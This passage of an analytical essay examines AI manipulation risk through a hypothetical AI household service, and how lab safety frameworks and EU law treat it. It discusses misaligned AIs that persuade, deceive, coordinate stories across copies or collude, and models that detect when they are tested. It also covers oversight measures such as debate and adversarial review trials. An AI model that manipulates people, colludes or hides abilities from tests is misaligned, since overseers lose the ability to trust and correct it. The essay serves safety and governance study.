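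Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially", so it's unclear whether a 14-point shift in opinion would count. The threshold covers only misuse by people who want to cause harm, so it excludes steering that nobody intends. Another part of the framework covers AIs with aims of their own.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. This is reasonable for an election campaign full of fake stories, which journalists can expose. It is much less reasonable for the household service, because the harm is slow enough that the clerks can retire before anyone realizes they are needed.

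The company may also take into account what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as manipulative and has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. Each company could reason this way and be right about its own model, and together they could still make manipulative AI available everywhere. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

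The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. Its highest level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The household service would never have reached that level, because saving $1,200 a year appears to be in everyone's natural interest.

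In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says persuasion didn't meet the criteria for inclusion. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI added that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

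In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion from the framework the one big change he definitely couldn't accept. He had thought its inclusion was one of the best things about the old framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it at the time. Another critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. But a safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change to the same magazine, arguing that persuasion is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon and is hard to evaluate before release.

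The defence is only half right. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a single conversation quite precisely, and a company could do the same before releasing a model, but it couldn't measure in advance what ten years of good advice will do to people's trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so any such test could miss dangerous abilities.

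OpenAI put manipulation back into its documents in May 2026 because regulators expect it there. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework defines tiers of increasingly dangerous models for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to address by monitoring for misuse after release. Monitoring may work against a network of fake accounts, but in the invented country, monitors would find millions of polite and accurate conversations about electricity tariffs, with no obvious sign of misuse.

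OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The hypothetical collapse would cause far greater losses, but through 200 separate office closures rather than a single incident. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company had since begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, though mainly because of hacking.

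### What European law covers

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that all of these conditions must be met.

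Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires intent. The ban applies if distortion is either the "objective" or the "effect" of the technique, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the word "effect" to an amendment meant to cover unintended results. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the European Commission's guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) takes them to mean that a provider or deployer must intend significant harm. The Act's preamble supports the reading that intent is not required. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, nobody needs to have intended the harm if it results from manipulative practices.

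According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, regulators should consider cumulative effects, scale, duration and whether people can reverse the harm. The guidelines' approach suits slow damage better than OpenAI's focus on a single incident.

The lie about keeping trained clerks could therefore be illegal, but a true, one-sided campaign probably wouldn't be. The guidelines permit "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper describes as an appeal to reason and emotion that explains the AI's objectives and how it works. An assistant that introduces itself as the contractor's would seem to qualify. One that posed as neutral might not, but a prosecutor would still have to show that families would otherwise have refused, and most would have enrolled anyway. The prosecutor would also need evidence in the first year that serious harm was reasonably likely. By the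 twelfth year there would be plenty of evidence, but a ban would then remove the country's only remaining system.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is broader. Makers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and signatories have to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, including through persuasion or deception. That could cover a campaign of selected facts, but not a popular service whose costs nobody has noticed, because there is no strategy behind it. The code also applies to the company that makes the model, whereas a government decides whether to close the offices.

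### Narrowing one AI's reach

Labelling arguments as AI-written does little to make them less persuasive, so limiting an AI's reach requires other safeguards. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests not letting copies of an AI share a large memory across government. That would make it harder for the copy advising a politician to coordinate its story with the copies helping her chief of staff and a friendly think tank.

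Making it harder for copies of a model to coordinate would hinder a scheme that needed planning. It wouldn't help if all the copies had the same bias from training, since they would give the same slanted account without coordinating. Using different companies' models in different ministries might help more, although the government would pay for several contracts and its systems would work together less smoothly.

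### Advisers who argue against the proposal

The next group of safeguards helps people see the downsides of a choice before they agree to it. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Two experiments tested whether debate helps human judges answer hard questions about a story they haven't read. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were correct 88% of the time, compared with 60% without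 any help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made non-expert judges more accurate. This counts against limiting persuasive power everywhere, because a persuasive critic is useful.

These results are encouraging, but the story contained the right answer, so a debater could quote the decisive line. No document shows how the household service will be working in its twelfth year. An AI opposing the service could still point out that nobody had budgeted for clerks, and that may be enough information for the parliament.

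A rival AI also needs an opportunity and a motive to speak up. A parliament could create the opportunity by giving an independent AI the contractor's records and guaranteed time before the vote. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests motivating AIs with deals that reward them for reporting their own lies. Nobody knows whether an AI that wanted to deceive people would accept such a deal, and two AIs with different goals might still collude.

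Honest advisers can also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two advisers misses a hidden cost 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But if the second adviser misses 60% of the costs that the first misses, both miss it 12% of the time, so the second opinion removes less than half of the risk.

Different AI systems often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shared training text is one likely reason. Two advisers could also make similar mistakes because they rely on the same figures from the contractor or answer the same narrow question, such as whether the service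 saves households money. Human experts offer less protection than they seem to if they draft their reports with the same AI.

The parliament could reduce the overlap by giving its advisers different jobs. One could estimate the savings while another, using separate data, looked only for effects the country couldn't undo. But an adviser whose job is to object will find something wrong with every proposal, and after a few years the parliament may treat the objections as a formality.

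### Keeping a way back

Being able to reverse the decision helps even when every adviser has missed the harm. A country could adopt the service in stages, let some regions stay out, set an expiry date or keep people trained. The table shows what would be lost over twelve years under several versions of these measures, compared with enrolling all ten million households at once. It uses the earlier assumption that faster hospital appointments save one life a year for every 100,000 households.

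| Measure | Savings lost or money spent | Lives lost through delay |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of households try the service for twelve years before anyone else joins | $129.6 billion | 1,080 |
| Another tenth of households join each year | $54 billion | 450 |
| One region with 5% of households stays out | $7.2 billion | 60 |
| 500 clerks stay in training | $480 million | 0 |
| Clerks take back 10,000 households for one month a year | $12 million | Fewer than 1 |

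Staged adoption works much better for harms that appear within a year or two than for slower ones. If a tenth of households join each year, 90% will have joined before the first group has had the service for ten years, so a problem that takes twelve years to appear will be discovered only after they have joined. A pilot long enough to reveal it would cost almost $130 billion. Even in such a pilot, the region could borrow clerks from its neighbours when something went wrong, so the service would look easier to leave than it would be once everyone had joined.

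A region that abstains is cheaper. Its clerks decide real claims, so an auditor can compare their refusals with the service's even after most families have stopped complaining. They can also train others if the country needs to return to the old system. Suppose that system employed 20,000 clerks, the region keeps 1,000 of them, and each trained clerk can train three more in a year. The country would have all 20,000 again in about 2.2 years. Starting with 500 reserve clerks, it would take about 2.7 years. If the only purpose is to restore the old system, the region costs fifteen times as much as the reserve and saves about half a year.

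The people in that region also bear the losses on everyone else's behalf. Other households could make up the region's lost savings for about $63 each a year, but they couldn't compensate families for late hospital appointments. It would be fairer to let the region join the hospital booking system and have people run only its taxes and benefits.

An expiry date makes the parliament decide again whether to keep the service, say every four years. At most renewals the service will have an excellent record, and members will probably renew it without much thought. They also couldn't credibly threaten to end it if nobody could replace it. The law could instead make renewal depend on a drill in which clerks do the service's work for 10,000 randomly chosen households for a month. If the clerks fail, the service should continue, because switching it off could cause the collapse that the expiry date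 was meant to prevent, but no more offices should close until they pass.

Maintaining a skill takes the same kind of practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble. Pilots can practise on ordinary flights, but 500 clerks would have no real claims to practise on, and the rules change every year. The monthly drill would give them current cases at very little cost. A minister looking for savings would also find it the easiest measure to cancel.

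### The missing tests

A trial of trusted advisers could start from the design of Google DeepMind's (2026) manipulation experiments. The company measures participants' attitudes, randomly assigns participants to different kinds of AI steering or to no AI, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. It records both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

A longer version could combine two of the tests suggested for the sceptics' case. It would compare people who have used an assistant for a year with new users, and give a random half of each group a rival AI as well. The assistant would recommend a savings plan with a small planted drawback, such as a withdrawal fee that the researchers later refund, and the rival would argue against the plan. The study would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups to reliably detect a fall in acceptance from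 50% to 45%, and more at the start to allow for dropouts.

If the rival's argument worked on new users but failed on those with a year's experience, the debate experiments would be overstating how well debate protects people. If it worked equally well on both, the trusted-adviser argument would be much weaker. Participants would have to consent beforehand to the possibility that the assistant might mislead them at some point, which could make them unusually careful, so the trial would probably underestimate the danger.

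A second kind of trial would test the reviewers. Researchers could write 40 attractive proposals with real benefits and plant a serious long-run harm in half of them, such as dependence on one supplier or the loss of a skill. Civil servants would review them alone, with one AI, with two AIs from different companies, or after a debate. The researchers should count false alarms as well as the harms that reviewers find, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find all 20 harms.

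An AI that has practised against a copy of the review should design some of the planted costs, or the trial would make the review look far safer than it is. A parliament could then compare reviewers' scores on these proposals with their scores on the others to judge how much to rely on its own scrutiny when a capable AI has helped to write a proposal.

Researchers can plant only costs that they have thought of. They could partly address this by disguising old products whose harm emerged decades later, such as leaded petrol, but today's AIs have been trained on accounts of these products and would probably recognise them. A review team with a perfect score might therefore catch familiar dangers but still approve a product that causes a new kind of harm, as CFCs once did.
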